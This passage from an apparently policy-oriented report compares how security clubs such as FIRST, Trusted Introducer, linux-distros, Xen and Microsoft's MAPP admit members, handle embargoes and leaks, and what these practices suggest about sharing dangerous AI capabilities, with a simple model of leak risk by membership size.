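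FIRST followed in 1990. The Russian security firm BI.ZONE (2017), announcing its own admission, said FIRST had grown from 11 founding teams to 369. SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) reports more than 820 teams in over 110 countries.

FIRST does not direct its members' work. According to a version of the FIRST operating rules archived in 2009, each team is "responsible to its constituents first". A bank's team therefore answers to the bank, and FIRST's main power over the team is to remove it.

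### How a team joins FIRST

FIRST (2023) describes an admission process of 15 steps, which it expects to take about seven months. The main ones are as follows.

1. The candidate finds two full members to sponsor it. The main sponsor should come from outside the candidate's parent organisation.
2. The candidate scores itself against a maturity model called SIM3 and must reach a minimum level on 11 points. It needs, for example, a mandate from senior management, a process for handling confidential information and at least three staff, who may be part-time.
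3. The main sponsor visits the candidate, in person or by video, and writes a report.
4. Both sponsors write letters of recommendation.
5. FIRST's secretariat checks the paperwork, and a membership committee reviews the application.
6. The secretariat sends the application to all member teams, which have about two weeks to object.
7. The board votes.

The secretariat takes any objection back to the candidate and its sponsors, who can try to resolve it. If they fail, FIRST rejects the application and formally notifies them. The team may apply again once it and its sponsors have convinced the secretariat that circumstances have changed. This is better treatment than India has had from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where the Indian government had to gather members' objections informally. But FIRST's process gives a rejected team nobody outside FIRST to appeal to.

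Sponsorship is an easy way to get good evidence about a candidate. In the suggested letter, the sponsor declares that it has worked with the candidate, and a team that has done so during a real attack knows things no form would reveal. But a competent team in a country with few members may not know anyone who can vouch for it. FIRST's staff can help with introductions, though a sponsor found this way will not know the team as well as one that has worked with it for years.

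FIRST's checks on whether a candidate can keep information secret are fairly light. A guide for sponsors by Ruefle, Rajnovic and colleagues (2020) gives the protection of shared information as one purpose of the site visit. Under the 2023 process, however, sponsors are "strongly encouraged" but not required to assess the candidate's physical and computer security. The light checks matter outside FIRST too, because Anthropic accepts full membership as a credential for testing firms that want its Red Team Access. Membership is decent evidence that a team is genuine and respected by its peers, but much weaker evidence that its staff can be trusted with a powerful tool for attacking computers.

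Once admitted, a team pays a fee and reviews its details every year. Associate members, a separate category, pay FIRST at least $2,500 a year, or possibly $1,000 if they are non-profits. These sums are small for a bank but could be significant for a university team in a poor country.

### Listed, accredited and certified teams in Europe

European response teams set up their own service, Trusted Introducer, in 2000. It belongs to TF-CSIRT, a community of mostly European teams, and has three levels of membership. The table compares these levels with full membership of FIRST.

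| | FIRST full member | Listed | Accredited | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Two sponsors | Two sponsors | Already listed | Accredited for at least eight months |
| Main check | Site visit and 11 points of SIM3 | Support from members and no unresolved objection | The team's own statements about how it works | Full-day workshop on site and 44 points of SIM3 |
| Fee | Annual | None | €800 once, then €1,200 a year | €1,800 in the first year, €800 in each of the next two |
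| Renewal | Yearly review of the team's details | New sponsorship every three years | Confirmation of details every four months | New assessment every three years |

Accreditation gives a team a vote and access to confidential contact details, discussions and emergency alerts. The Open CSIRT Foundation's *Invitation Package for TI "Accredited" Status* (2025) explains that accreditation establishes only that a team's statements are up to date and come from that team. Certification, which is voluntary, addresses whether the statements are true. Trust at the accredited level therefore depends mostly on what teams write about themselves.

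For certification, assessors score each of SIM3's 44 points from 0 to 4. TF-CSIRT describes 0 as nothing in place, 2 as a written procedure, 3 as one that management has approved and 4 as one that is also audited. The required levels are public. Trusted Introducer (2010), for instance, required approved rules on staffing and attendance at three of any nine consecutive meetings. A team that falls short can see exactly what to improve, which an applicant to OpenAI's or Anthropic's programme often cannot. But SIM3 measures how well a team is organised, and a well-organised team could still work for a hostile government.

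Requiring listed teams to find new sponsors is useful because a team that has gone quiet or lost its colleagues' confidence will struggle to find them, and so drops out of the directory without anyone having to accuse it of anything. According to TF-CSIRT's *TI Listing*, a rejected candidate may reapply at once, but after three rejections in a row, any further application fails automatically unless the steering committee agrees to consider it.

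Accredited teams elect the steering committee, and TF-CSIRT publishes the results of votes going back to 2016, usually with the number of votes on each side. An attacker could hardly use this information about process.

### What the Traffic Light Protocol can and cannot do

Most response teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of four labels, to tell one another quickly how widely a piece of information may be shared. British officials devised the protocol in the early 2000s, and FIRST now maintains it. The source of the information chooses the label.

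Suppose a university's response team discovers that intruders got in through a previously unknown flaw in a popular remote-access program. The table shows the path of the team's report from the first phone call to publication.

| Label | Who may receive the information | The university's report |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals the source tells | An analyst explains the flaw to four engineers at the manufacturer, who may not tell even their colleagues |
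| AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | The manufacturer can brief its programmers and warn customers who need to protect themselves |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Response teams pass the signs of an attack to one another, but do not post them online |
| CLEAR | Anyone | With a fix available, the university and the manufacturer publish the details |

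AMBER+STRICT, a stricter version of AMBER, limits the information to the recipient's organisation. The university might choose it while the manufacturer is still writing the fix, so that programmers can work on the flaw before customers hear of it. Software makers often also agree on an embargo, a period of secrecy with an end date.

Only the university can relax the label, so the manufacturer must ask it before warning another company while the report is still RED. This is originator control, the rule that information received from a partner may not be passed on without that partner's consent. FIRST's 2009 rules also barred members from passing on information that came with no instructions.

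The protocol has no technical enforcement. A label is a few words at the top of a message, and it cannot stop a recipient from forwarding a RED report. Encryption would protect the message in transit but would not prevent the person who opens it from sharing it. A source that suspects a leak can stop sharing with the recipient, and a club can suspend that recipient, but someone has to identify who leaked the information first. That may be possible when four engineers had the information, but it is close to hopeless when 800 teams received it.

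Labels are therefore best at preventing honest mistakes, such as a helpful colleague posting a warning too early. They offer little protection against a recipient who means to sell the information, so the choice of whom to tell matters more than the label's colour. FIRST strongly recommends the protocol but does not require it, although its application form asks candidates how they use it. Trusted Introducer requires it, and in 2017 its members voted by 43 to none, with two abstentions, to keep the requirement.

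A restrictive label can also hide how a group behaves. TF-CSIRT's *Dispute Resolution Procedure* requires a team to mark any complaint about another team RED and send it to the steering committee. The committee hears the other side if it thinks the complaint is serious, and its decision is final. Confidentiality makes sense for a complaint that describes a live attack, but it is harder to justify for a complaint that a team never answers its e-mail.

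### Huawei's suspension in 2019

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department placed Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List. Companies on this list are subject to special licensing requirements, as IETF's *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019) explains. FIRST, which is registered in the United States and has to obey US law, suspended Huawei in September.

TechNode (2019) reported that FIRST gave compliance with the export rules as its reason for the suspension. The Council on Foreign Relations (2019) more specifically attributed it to doubt about whether the information members shared could count as a restricted export. US export rules mostly do not apply to published information, so the confidentiality that made FIRST's exchanges valuable also made them legally risky.

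No one seems to have accused Huawei of leaking anything or breaking FIRST's rules. Its equipment ran in phone networks around the world, and TechNode pointed out that cutting its security team off from warnings could put a vast number of users at risk. FIRST apparently had similar concerns, since it called for response organisations to be allowed to cooperate. But the export rule was unclear, and it was reasonable for a small association not to risk breaking it. The Commerce Department could have removed the doubt by stating that warnings about attacks were exempt.

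According to Huawei's entry in the TF-CSIRT directory, last changed in November 2025, it has not been a member of FIRST since 2 September 2019. It became a listed team at Trusted Introducer in 2020, but twice failed to win accreditation. The first attempt lasted two months. The second ran from September 2023 to December 2024, although the current rules allow a candidate only three months unless Trusted Introducer causes the delay. The directory gives no reason for either outcome, so an outsider cannot tell whether Huawei missed a requirement or the organisers distrusted it.

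### The Russian and Belarusian suspensions in 2022

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, TF-CSIRT's steering committee suspended RU-CERT, a long-established Russian team, and CERT.BY of Belarus. Fifteen members of the community had proposed or seconded the motion. Six committee members voted in favour and two could not attend. The published record includes no reason for the suspension.

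FIRST suspended Russian teams the following month. Kaspersky (2022), the Russian security company, announced on 28 March that its industrial-security team had been notified by letter of a temporary suspension. CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet hostile to the decision, names eight suspended Russian teams, including those of the central bank and several private security firms, and says Belarus was treated the same way. Kaspersky's statement mentions no alleged breach of the rules, and the range of teams suggests that FIRST chose them by nationality.

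It is unclear how well either decision fitted the clubs' own procedures. Under FIRST's 2009 rules, two thirds of the steering committee could suspend a member once the committee had begun to revoke its membership, for reasons such as failing to cooperate or to pay the fee. The member had a right to reply before revocation but not before suspension. If those rules still applied in 2022, a team's country was not a listed ground, though the committee could perhaps have stretched "failure to contribute to the purposes and goals" to cover it.

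Kaspersky argued that the suspension called into question "the fundamental principle of trust" and hurt the whole industry. It had a commercial interest in staying, but its concern has a practical basis. When criminals attack a French hospital from a server in Moscow, a Russian response team may be the quickest way to get the server shut down. But a Ukrainian power company could hardly describe its weaknesses on a mailing list that included Russian state bodies. That is a strong reason to remove those bodies from confidential discussions immediately, but a weaker one for treating a private firm the same way for years without examining its case.

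TF-CSIRT (2023) has since written down a procedure. The steering committee can suspend a team by majority vote, and it votes on reinstatement once the team has "fully remedied" the cause. This condition makes sense for a team that has stopped answering messages, but RU-CERT cannot meet it because it has no power to end a war. A suspended team keeps the right to complain to a higher board, but the clauses that create this right concern the dismissal of committee members, require support from five accredited teams, and do not provide for an appeal against the suspension itself.

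In August 2026 TF-CSIRT's entry for RU-CERT still showed its accreditation as suspended. The entry also describes RU-CERT as a full member of FIRST since 2002, and Ransomware.live's *8 CSIRTs / CERTs in Russian Federation* (2025) lists seven other Russian teams, with FIRST as its source. Neither shows whether FIRST has suspended the teams. An AI company, or anyone else who used such directories to check a credential, could mistake a suspended team for one in good standing.

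### The CVE catalogue's dependence on one sponsor

Response teams also depend on shared services that need funding. One of the most important is the CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that teams can tell when they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue with money from the US government.

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its contract would expire the next day. The news alarmed security teams around the world, most of which had never needed to think about who paid for the numbers. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment, and the service continued without interruption.

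The scare prompted others to prepare alternatives. Several board members announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to free the catalogue from reliance on a single government. The EU opened its own vulnerability database in May, although that database also uses CVE numbers. In September CISA argued that the catalogue should remain under public leadership and said it was looking at more varied sources of funding. Government sponsorship has some merit, since a catalogue that depended on software companies might come under pressure to play down their flaws. But if the catalogue relies on a single government contract, a budget decision unrelated to its performance can shut it down.

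FIRST and TF-CSIRT are less exposed because many teams pay fees. The quorum in TF-CSIRT's September 2024 election implies about 318 accredited teams, which would bring in roughly €380,000 a year at the 2025 rate. No single team could close the service by leaving. TF-CSIRT still needed help when it became independent of GÉANT, the European research network that had been its legal and financial home until 2022. According to Burdiek, RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, offered money and office space for one or two staff in return for a seat on the new organisation's supervisory board.

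## How do advance-warning lists for software flaws deal with unfairness and leaks?

Open-source projects limit unfairness in their lists by publishing the entry rules and members' names, and by ending secrecy within weeks. Leaks are much harder to handle because the people running a list can rarely prove who was responsible. Microsoft has expelled a member for leaking, but it has also restricted members because of the laws of the countries they work in.

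### Why some firms hear first

Once a fix for a software flaw is published, anyone can compare the new code with the old, see what was wrong, and attack users who have not yet updated. The makers of widely used software therefore often warn the companies that distribute or run it a few days before publication, under an embargo, so that everyone's updates are ready on the same day. The Xen Project makes software that lets one computer run many separate "virtual machines" for different customers. Its *Security policy* gives the aim of advance warning as reducing the number of users who are vulnerable but cannot get a fix.

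Companies outside the embargo start work on a flaw the same day attackers do. This disadvantage can be serious, as it was with Spectre and Meltdown, design faults in processors that let one program read another's secrets, such as passwords. A Google researcher reported them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but news reports forced them to publish on 3 January. The largest cloud companies had by then been preparing for months, but several smaller ones learned of the flaws from the press and set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. The CERT Coordination Center had not known about the flaws either, and at first it recommended replacing the processor.

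Leaders of a US House of Representatives committee asked seven companies, including Intel, Amazon and Google, why they had kept the flaws secret and how they had chosen whom to tell. Intel replied that it had not warned the government's response team before publication because it had seen no sign of attacks. According to press reports, Intel had already told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. The committee was a forum in Bovens's sense, but it acted only after the flaws were public and imposed no consequences. The companies had no published criteria for whom to tell, so a small cloud company that was left out could complain of unfairness but could not point to a broken rule.

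### linux-distros and its public record

A Linux distribution combines the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with thousands of other programs. Distributors get early warning of flaws through a private mailing list, linux-distros. Openwall, a security project, hosts the list, belongs to it, and publishes its rules in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. The other members include Amazon, Microsoft, and volunteer projects such as Debian and Arch Linux.

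A distribution that wants to join must meet nine criteria.

- It is an actively maintained, Unix-like system with a substantial amount of open-source software.
- It has users outside its own organisation.
- It has a public record, going back at least a year, of fixing security flaws within ten days of their publication.
- It does more than rebuild another distribution, or can show why early warning would still speed up its fixes.
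- It takes part in the relevant public communities.
- It accepts the list's policy.
- It is willing to share the list's work.
- It can handle encrypted e-mail.
- A list member, or an unconnected person with years of activity on the public list, vouches for one of its staff.

The third criterion is especially useful because it tests whether the applicant needs advance warning. A distribution that takes months to release a fix would gain almost nothing from a week's notice, so the list can refuse it without deciding whether it is trustworthy.

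The community discusses membership applications on oss-security, a public mailing list where applicants can read objections and answer them. When a team from Rocky Linux applied in 2023, one participant argued that open community groups could not keep anything secret and were therefore ineligible. Stanley (2023), in *linux-distros list membership application*, challenged him to explain whether he objected to Rocky's arrangements or to all such groups. A Rocky team and a community group from the CentOS project are now members.

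An embargo on linux-distros may last at most 14 days, preferably less than seven. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the 14 days start with the first message to the list, whether or not a fix exists. When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must describe it on oss-security in enough detail for non-members to fix it too. Working attack code may be withheld a little longer, ideally no more than 30 days.

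During the embargo, members may use the information only to prepare fixes. They may not tell their customers about the flaw or send them the fix early, even without explaining it, so a company that pays Red Hat for support gets no head start over someone who uses Debian for free. In rare, extreme cases, a member may also use the information to protect its own most essential systems.

Members must also contribute work in return for their place. Openwall's page lists the jobs assigned to named members, such as testing proposed fixes (Ubuntu) and watching for signs of a leak (Amazon). Several of the backup positions for these jobs are vacant. A member that leaks information must tell the list at once, investigate, and report how far the information spread, but the rules set out no penalty or expulsion procedure.

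Openwall (2026) gives unusually detailed statistics for the list, including when each report arrived and its planned and actual publication dates. Members received 139 reports between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days, compared with 79 reports and a median of 7.0 days in all of 2025, according to Openwall. The list therefore handled about twice as many reports a month without keeping them secret for longer.

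Nine of the 2026 embargoes broke the limit by lasting more than 15 days. Some of these breaches are less serious than they look, because two of the flaws had already become public elsewhere within 12 days, and the person who reported another withdrew the report. The longest embargo, at 58 days, covered a report whose sender had asked for 90 days. That report eventually appeared in public under the label "AI slop". Four of the nine reports were published in one week in August, which suggests that someone was clearing a backlog.

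Nobody had compiled the embargo statistics for a while when Openwall (2023) produced them retrospectively, found a few reports that members had mishandled, and published those. Counting embargoes therefore also served as a form of supervision. But it depended on one member finding the time, and outsiders have to trust that member's reading of the private messages.

### How Xen came to publish its criteria and recipients

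A flaw in Xen, which runs virtual machines, can let one customer on a shared computer break into the others' virtual machines. Xen's early rules kept advance warnings mainly for large operators, with 300,000 virtual machines as a rule of thumb, and allowed case-by-case exceptions. After a serious flaw in 2012, Xen's developers and users argued over who should get the warnings. Small hosting companies compete with Amazon, so a warning that only Amazon receives also gives it a commercial advantage.

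The project opened the question to public discussion, and in May 2013 it announced a final week of community review for new rules that widened eligibility and defined it more clearly (Xen Project, 2013). A hosting company of any size now qualifies if it offers a genuine service to the public. The threshold of 300,000 applies only to organisations that run Xen for their own use.

In late September 2014, cloud companies began restarting large numbers of machines to fix another serious flaw, XSA-108, before it became public. Their customers and competitors could tell that something was wrong. Xen added 24 organisations to the list between 26 and 30 September, according to its change history. XSA-108 became public on 1 October, so the newest members had about a day to prepare.

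Xen Project then held another consultation, on questions such as what members could tell their customers and whether they could install a fix early. In February 2015, it approved changes that let members reveal that an issue exists, along with its number and planned publication date. Members may also install fixes on their live systems during the embargo if Xen's security team agrees, which it normally does.

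Early installation protects a member's customers several days sooner than everyone else's. linux-distros forbids it in almost all cases, which is fairer to users of different systems but leaves more of them exposed until publication day. Xen's choice to allow it is probably right for cloud hosting, where a single member may serve thousands of businesses. But it also makes a place on the list more valuable, so wrongly refusing an applicant does more harm.

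Xen handles applications on a public mailing list. The applicant must link to public web pages that prove it meets the criteria, and the security team posts its decision publicly. A rejected applicant can appeal through the project's governance. The list of about 75 recipients is also public, and its change history records when most of them joined and when others left. For example, Xen removed Intel in 2015 after reviewing the membership.

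The security team has little freedom to make exceptions. The developer Ian Jackson submitted a change that deleted the clause on considering other organisations case by case. When France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, applied in 2021, the team replied in public that an organisation that monitors flaws and alerts others did not fit any category, though some of the bodies ANSSI serves might qualify themselves (Xen Project's *Follow-up on ANSSI request to join Xen predisclosure list* (2021)). The result looks harsh, because few applicants have a better claim to speak for people at risk than a national security agency. But ANSSI learned exactly why it had failed, and a small hosting company could see that a government got no special treatment.

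Some decisions have to stay private during an embargo, but Xen's policy is to disclose controversial ones to the community afterwards, partly as guidance for similar cases. Since January 2026, only Xen's security team can move the publication date once the list has received a warning, so members can no longer press the person who found the flaw for more time.

### Proven and suspected leaks at Microsoft

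The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security-software companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products, which they use to block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the fixes. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* calls the entry requirements "objective, measurable, and tailored". However, Microsoft decides who can be a member "in its sole discretion", much as Anthropic does when it withdraws access to its models.

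The best-established leak from the programme happened in 2012. Code for exploiting a Windows flaw appeared online, and SecurityWeek reported that it contained markers used by Microsoft's security team. The researcher who found the flaw had given his work to a company that buys such reports, which denied leaking it. Microsoft investigated, announced that the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech had broken its confidentiality agreement, and expelled it. The markers are good evidence that the code came through Microsoft. The public has only Microsoft's word that DPTech was responsible, although Microsoft had little reason to invent an embarrassing leak from its own programme.

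Two later leaks are only suspected. Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange e-mail servers in 2021, before a worldwide hacking campaign. In July 2025 attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state and investigated whether a MAPP member had tipped them off. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that a spokesman would not discuss the findings and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

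Microsoft restricted some members anyway. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer receive sample attack code, and would get a general written description only when the fix came out. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, overstated the change, because the companies remained members. Microsoft has since set up a separate tier that gives them general information six hours before its monthly release. Other new members get guidance 24 hours before the release, and experienced partners get it five days before.

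Six hours is not much time to build and test protection, so customers of Chinese security companies may be less safe on release day, even if their supplier has never leaked anything. It is fair for Microsoft to take a precaution without proof against a particular company, but it should not present that precaution as a finding of guilt, and in this case it did not.

### When national law conflicts with a promise of secrecy

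Microsoft's new rule responds mainly to a 2021 Chinese regulation. According to Claims Journal, the regulation requires any company or researcher who finds a flaw to report it to China's industry ministry within 48 hours. If the ministry passes these reports to state hackers, the hackers may have an attack ready before users have a fix.

The regulation's text is narrower than that description. It requires only the maker of an affected product to report a flaw within two days, and encourages others to report flaws voluntarily. A Chinese antivirus company that hears about a Windows flaw from Microsoft may have no strict duty to report it, but the company depends on the government's goodwill. In December 2021 the ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud division from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the division had not promptly told the ministry about a serious flaw in Log4j,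 a widely used piece of software. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to Log4j's developers, as good practice requires. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told Claims Journal that Chinese members have to respond to such incentives.

Xen, whose list includes Alibaba and Huawei, may have a more direct conflict. If a flaw in Xen affected a Huawei product, Huawei would apparently have to report it within two days, but Xen usually requires members to keep it secret for two working weeks. A confidentiality agreement cannot settle this, because a company will not normally break its own country's law to keep a promise to a foreign software project.

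A club has three realistic choices in such a case: exclude the company, limit or delay the information it receives, or accept that a government may find out. Microsoft combined the second choice with a test based on a country's law rather than on where a company's owners come from. This is easier to defend than the nationality-based ban on Anthropic's models in June 2026. An affected company at least knows the reason and could, in principle, argue that the law does not apply to it, but it cannot regain the information through good behaviour.

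### When the secret gets out without a leak

An early disclosure does not prove that a list member leaked the details. On 30 April 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a serious Linux flaw known as Dirty Frag. The linux-distros list received it on 7 May with a request for a five-day embargo, but the details were public within four hours. According to The Record's *dirty frag linux kernel hit by second major bug*, Kim said an unrelated third party had published an exploit, so he released his own account.

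SiCk (2026) wrote in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that at least one of the exploits in circulation, SiCk's own, came from a fix the kernel's developers had already posted publicly, although the timing would make anyone suspect the list. SiCk had an interest in denying a breach, but the explanation is plausible because a skilled attacker can write an exploit from a public fix. If linux-distros had suspended a member because of the timing alone, it might well have punished an innocent one.

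The kernel's developers avoid both favouritism and leaks more simply, by warning nobody. When another Linux flaw, Copy Fail, became public in April 2026, distributors complained that they had received no useful notice. The developers had given it a severity score of 7.8 four days earlier, but it did not stand out among the 168 flaws they scored that day. Openwall's founder asked the developers for about a week's warning of the most serious cases. The kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, replied that the team is not allowed to notify anyone early, because it would then have to tell everyone about everything. He said government agencies and lawyers had agreed to the team's work only on those terms. The policy treats all distributors equally but leaves them unprepared when someone publishes an attack.

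AI is making secrecy less useful. If one researcher finds a flaw with an AI model, others with similar tools may find it the same week, and some of them may be criminals. In *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) quotes Linux creator Linus Torvalds as proposing a rule that "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public". Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines* reports that the kernel project adopted milder guidance, under which people should usually discuss such flaws in public but keep attack code private. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, pointed to similar doubts about secrecy among the maintainers of software that looks up internet addresses.

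Embargoes are still used, as the 139 reports to linux-distros show. But if rediscovery becomes common, people outside a list will be at greater risk, because attackers will know about flaws that those people have not been told about. That strengthens the case for short embargo limits like the one at linux-distros.

### What an outsider can check

The table shows which parts of each list's conduct someone outside it can examine.

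| | linux-distros | Xen | Microsoft's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Microsoft keeps full discretion |
| Reasons for refusing an applicant | Mostly; the discussion is public | Yes; the security team posts its decision | No |
| Names of members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of each embargo | Yes, with planned and actual dates | Partly; the usual timetable is public | Partly; the notice for each tier is public |
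| Contested decisions made in secret | Partly, through the statistics | Yes, after the embargo | No |
| Whether members keep the secret | No | No | Only if Microsoft announces a breach |

Publishing the members' names has not obviously harmed any of the three programmes, even though it shows attackers whom to target. The information that Xen and linux-distros publish about their own conduct takes little effort to produce, because most of it is messages that members would have written anyway. Microsoft chooses to keep its refusals private. Security does not require this, since details of a security company's failed application would not help anyone attack Windows.

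None of the lists can show outsiders that its members keep secrets, because a leak may leave no trace. The best available check is a marker in the shared material, like the one that helped trace the 2012 leak. A host that gave each member a slightly different copy could sometimes identify the source of a leak, but only if the leaked copy was found.

### Would a fixed delay work without a patch?

Disclosure after a set number of days works for most software flaws because the danger falls quickly once users install a fix. linux-distros will even publish without a fix, since a firm deadline pushes developers to hurry and users can sometimes switch off the affected feature. Spectre is a harder case because no update could remove the fault from processors already in use, but publication allowed browser and operating system makers to build defences that made attacks much more difficult.

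A recipe for a nerve agent would still work long after a 14-day deadline, and no deadline would make chemists develop a defence that everyone could install. An AI model's ability to write attack code falls between that case and an ordinary software flaw. The individual flaws the model finds can follow the normal timetable, as those from Project Glasswing can, but a method for getting round the model's safeguards may remain useful for as long as the model is available. For hazards like these, a club should release the details only after a particular event, such as when the model is withdrawn, and accept that this may never happen.

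The club's own decisions usually become less sensitive over time, even if the hazard remains. A club could therefore publish its refusals and the reasons for them after a delay, for example two years, with the technical details removed. The Linux kernel's security team, by contrast, gets flaws fixed quickly but keeps the reports and discussions confidential "in perpetuity", according to the Linux kernel documentation, so outsiders can never learn whether it treated a report badly.

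## How many members should a club have, and on what grounds may it exclude others?

A club should stop growing when the next member would add more risk than benefit, but the best size is hard to calculate because nobody knows how likely a member is to leak. US competition law lets a club of businesses refuse applicants for security reasons, but it restricts entry rules much more strictly when members can use them to keep out competitors.

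### Buchanan's theory of clubs

In 1965 the economist James Buchanan published a theory of clubs, meaning groups that share something neither purely private nor open to everyone. Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains it with a swimming pool. Each family that joins lowers everyone's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The best number of members and the best size of pool therefore depend on each other, so Buchanan solved for both together.

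A warning about a software flaw does not get crowded in this way, because each recipient learns just as much from it however many others receive it. The main drawback of adding a member is the extra chance of a leak. The size of the pool corresponds to how much dangerous information or capability each member receives, so a club can admit more people if it gives them less.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to who is harmed. According to *Retrospectives*, an article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, Buchanan devised the idea of clubs so that each person could pay exactly what they wanted for a shared service. Swimmers can leave a crowded pool, but outsiders cannot opt out of the harm from a leak. A club that considers only its members' losses will tend to admit too many people, while one whose members profit from being exclusive may admit too few.

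### A simple model of leaks

A short formula adds the risk of a leak to Buchanan's theory:

V(n) = B(n) − L[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

- n is the number of members.
- V(n) is the net value of the club over a year, to members and outsiders together.
- B(n) is the benefit over the year of giving n members access.
- L is the harm, in the same units as B(n), if the secret gets out at least once.
- p is the chance that any one member leaks it during the year.

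Each member keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all n members keep it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one member leaks it.

Suppose each member independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret in a given year. With 50 members, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. With 200 members, it is about 63%. Project Glasswing had roughly 50 members before its June expansion and 200 after it, but the 0.5% is an illustration, not an estimate for Anthropic's partners.

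Each new member adds less risk than the one before. The first adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a leak, the 51st adds 0.39 and the 201st only 0.18, because by then the secret will probably get out anyway. An applicant whose access would bring a benefit worth 0.3% of L is therefore worth admitting as the 201st member but not as the 51st.

Under the model, the best choice can therefore be either a very small club or wide release. A medium-sized club is best only if the benefit from each new member falls faster than the risk each one adds. That is plausible for a group like Glasswing, because fixing Microsoft's or Google's software protects an enormous number of people, and fixing the 200th member's is likely to protect far fewer.

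The risk added by each new member shrinks only if the club holds a single secret, so that a second leak does little further harm. The linux-distros mailing list receives a report of a new software flaw every two or three days, and each leak would do fresh damage. For a club like that, the number of leaks matters more than the chance of at least one. If each member had a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year, 50 members would leak about once every four years and 200 members about once a year, so each new member would add the same expected harm.

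### How vetting, logging and tiers change the result

The formula assumes that all members are equally likely to leak, and that one member's leak does not make another's more likely. Neither is true of real clubs. The table shows how the result changes under different arrangements, assuming each member has a 0.5% risk of leaking unless otherwise noted.

| Club | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
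|---|---|
| 50 members | 22% |
| 200 members | 63% |
| 200 members, if logging halves each one's risk | 39% |
| 200 members, 20 with a risk of 3.2% and 180 with a risk of 0.2% | 64% |
| The same club without the 20 riskier members | 30% |
| 200 members, of whom only 50 receive the most dangerous material | 22% for that material |
| 200 members, if the secret lasts only a week | 2% |

The average risk in the fourth row is still 0.5%, and the total hardly changes. But refusing the 20 riskiest members cuts the chance of a leak by more than half, while refusing 20 of the others would cut it only from 64% to 62%. A club that can tell which applicants are risky gains much more from vetting than from a strict limit on numbers.

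Logging each member's activity should discourage misuse, because members know the host can trace it to them. If logging halves the risk each member poses, a club of 200 with logging is about as safe as a club of 100 without it. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since a log of what someone asked an AI model does not record what they later told a friend.

Tiers apply the second half of Buchanan's theory by giving most members access to a smaller pool. Cutting off a member mainly reduces L, the harm from a leak, and works only if the host notices the leak and still controls what it shared. An AI host usually keeps that control. The last row helps explain why advance-warning lists can admit dozens of members, although a member may be more tempted to leak in the week when a flaw is most valuable.

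Leaks may also be connected. Two members that use the same cloud provider could both lose the secret in one break-in. For a given p, such shared weaknesses make a year with no leaks more likely, but also make several members more likely to leak at once. The formula also leaves out the host's own suppliers, such as the vendor through which intruders apparently reached Mythos Preview.

The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows p, each member's yearly chance of leaking, and a club learns little about it from its own record. If 50 members each had a 6% chance of leaking in a given year, the club would still get through about one year in 20 without a leak. A single year without a leak is therefore weak evidence that members are trustworthy, even if the club would have noticed every leak.

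### Three ways to decide who gets in

The leak model does not settle who should judge applicants. The host can decide alone, the members can decide by consensus, or a third party can apply published criteria.

| | Host decides alone | Members decide by consensus | Third party applies published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast; Anthropic added about 150 organisations within two months | Slow; the Nuclear Suppliers Group has made no membership decisions since 2018 | Probably weeks for a clear case, longer if the criteria need changing |
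| Risk of capture | High; the host may favour its customers and keep out its competitors | High; members may keep out their own rivals | Lower, but depends on who writes the criteria and who pays the third party |
| Risk of deadlock | Low | High, and rises with membership | Low, unless the criteria are vague |

Consensus gets harder as a club grows because each new member adds another chance of an objection, just as it adds another chance of a leak. If each member had an independent 1% chance of objecting to an applicant, a club of 50 would turn away about 40% of applicants and a club of 200 about 87%. Real objections are not independent, since allies often vote together and a powerful member can persuade others to drop their objections, as the United States did over the exemption for India. But a large club that gives every member a veto will probably stop growing, even if growth would be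 safe.

An outside assessor has less stake than the host or the members in which applicants succeed, but it may still depend on whoever pays it. An assessor that the host can replace will hesitate to overrule the host, and one funded by applicants' fees has a reason to approve applicants. Outside assessors also know less about the technology, so their criteria may be out of date when a new model comes out.

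Closed clubs have little experience with letting an independent body decide who joins. Anthropic comes closest by accepting FIRST membership as a credential, but it still makes the final decision itself. The Xen project's own security team applies published criteria for its list quickly and gives its reasons in public, which suggests that publishing the criteria provides much of the benefit of independent admission.

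### The bird-flu papers of 2012

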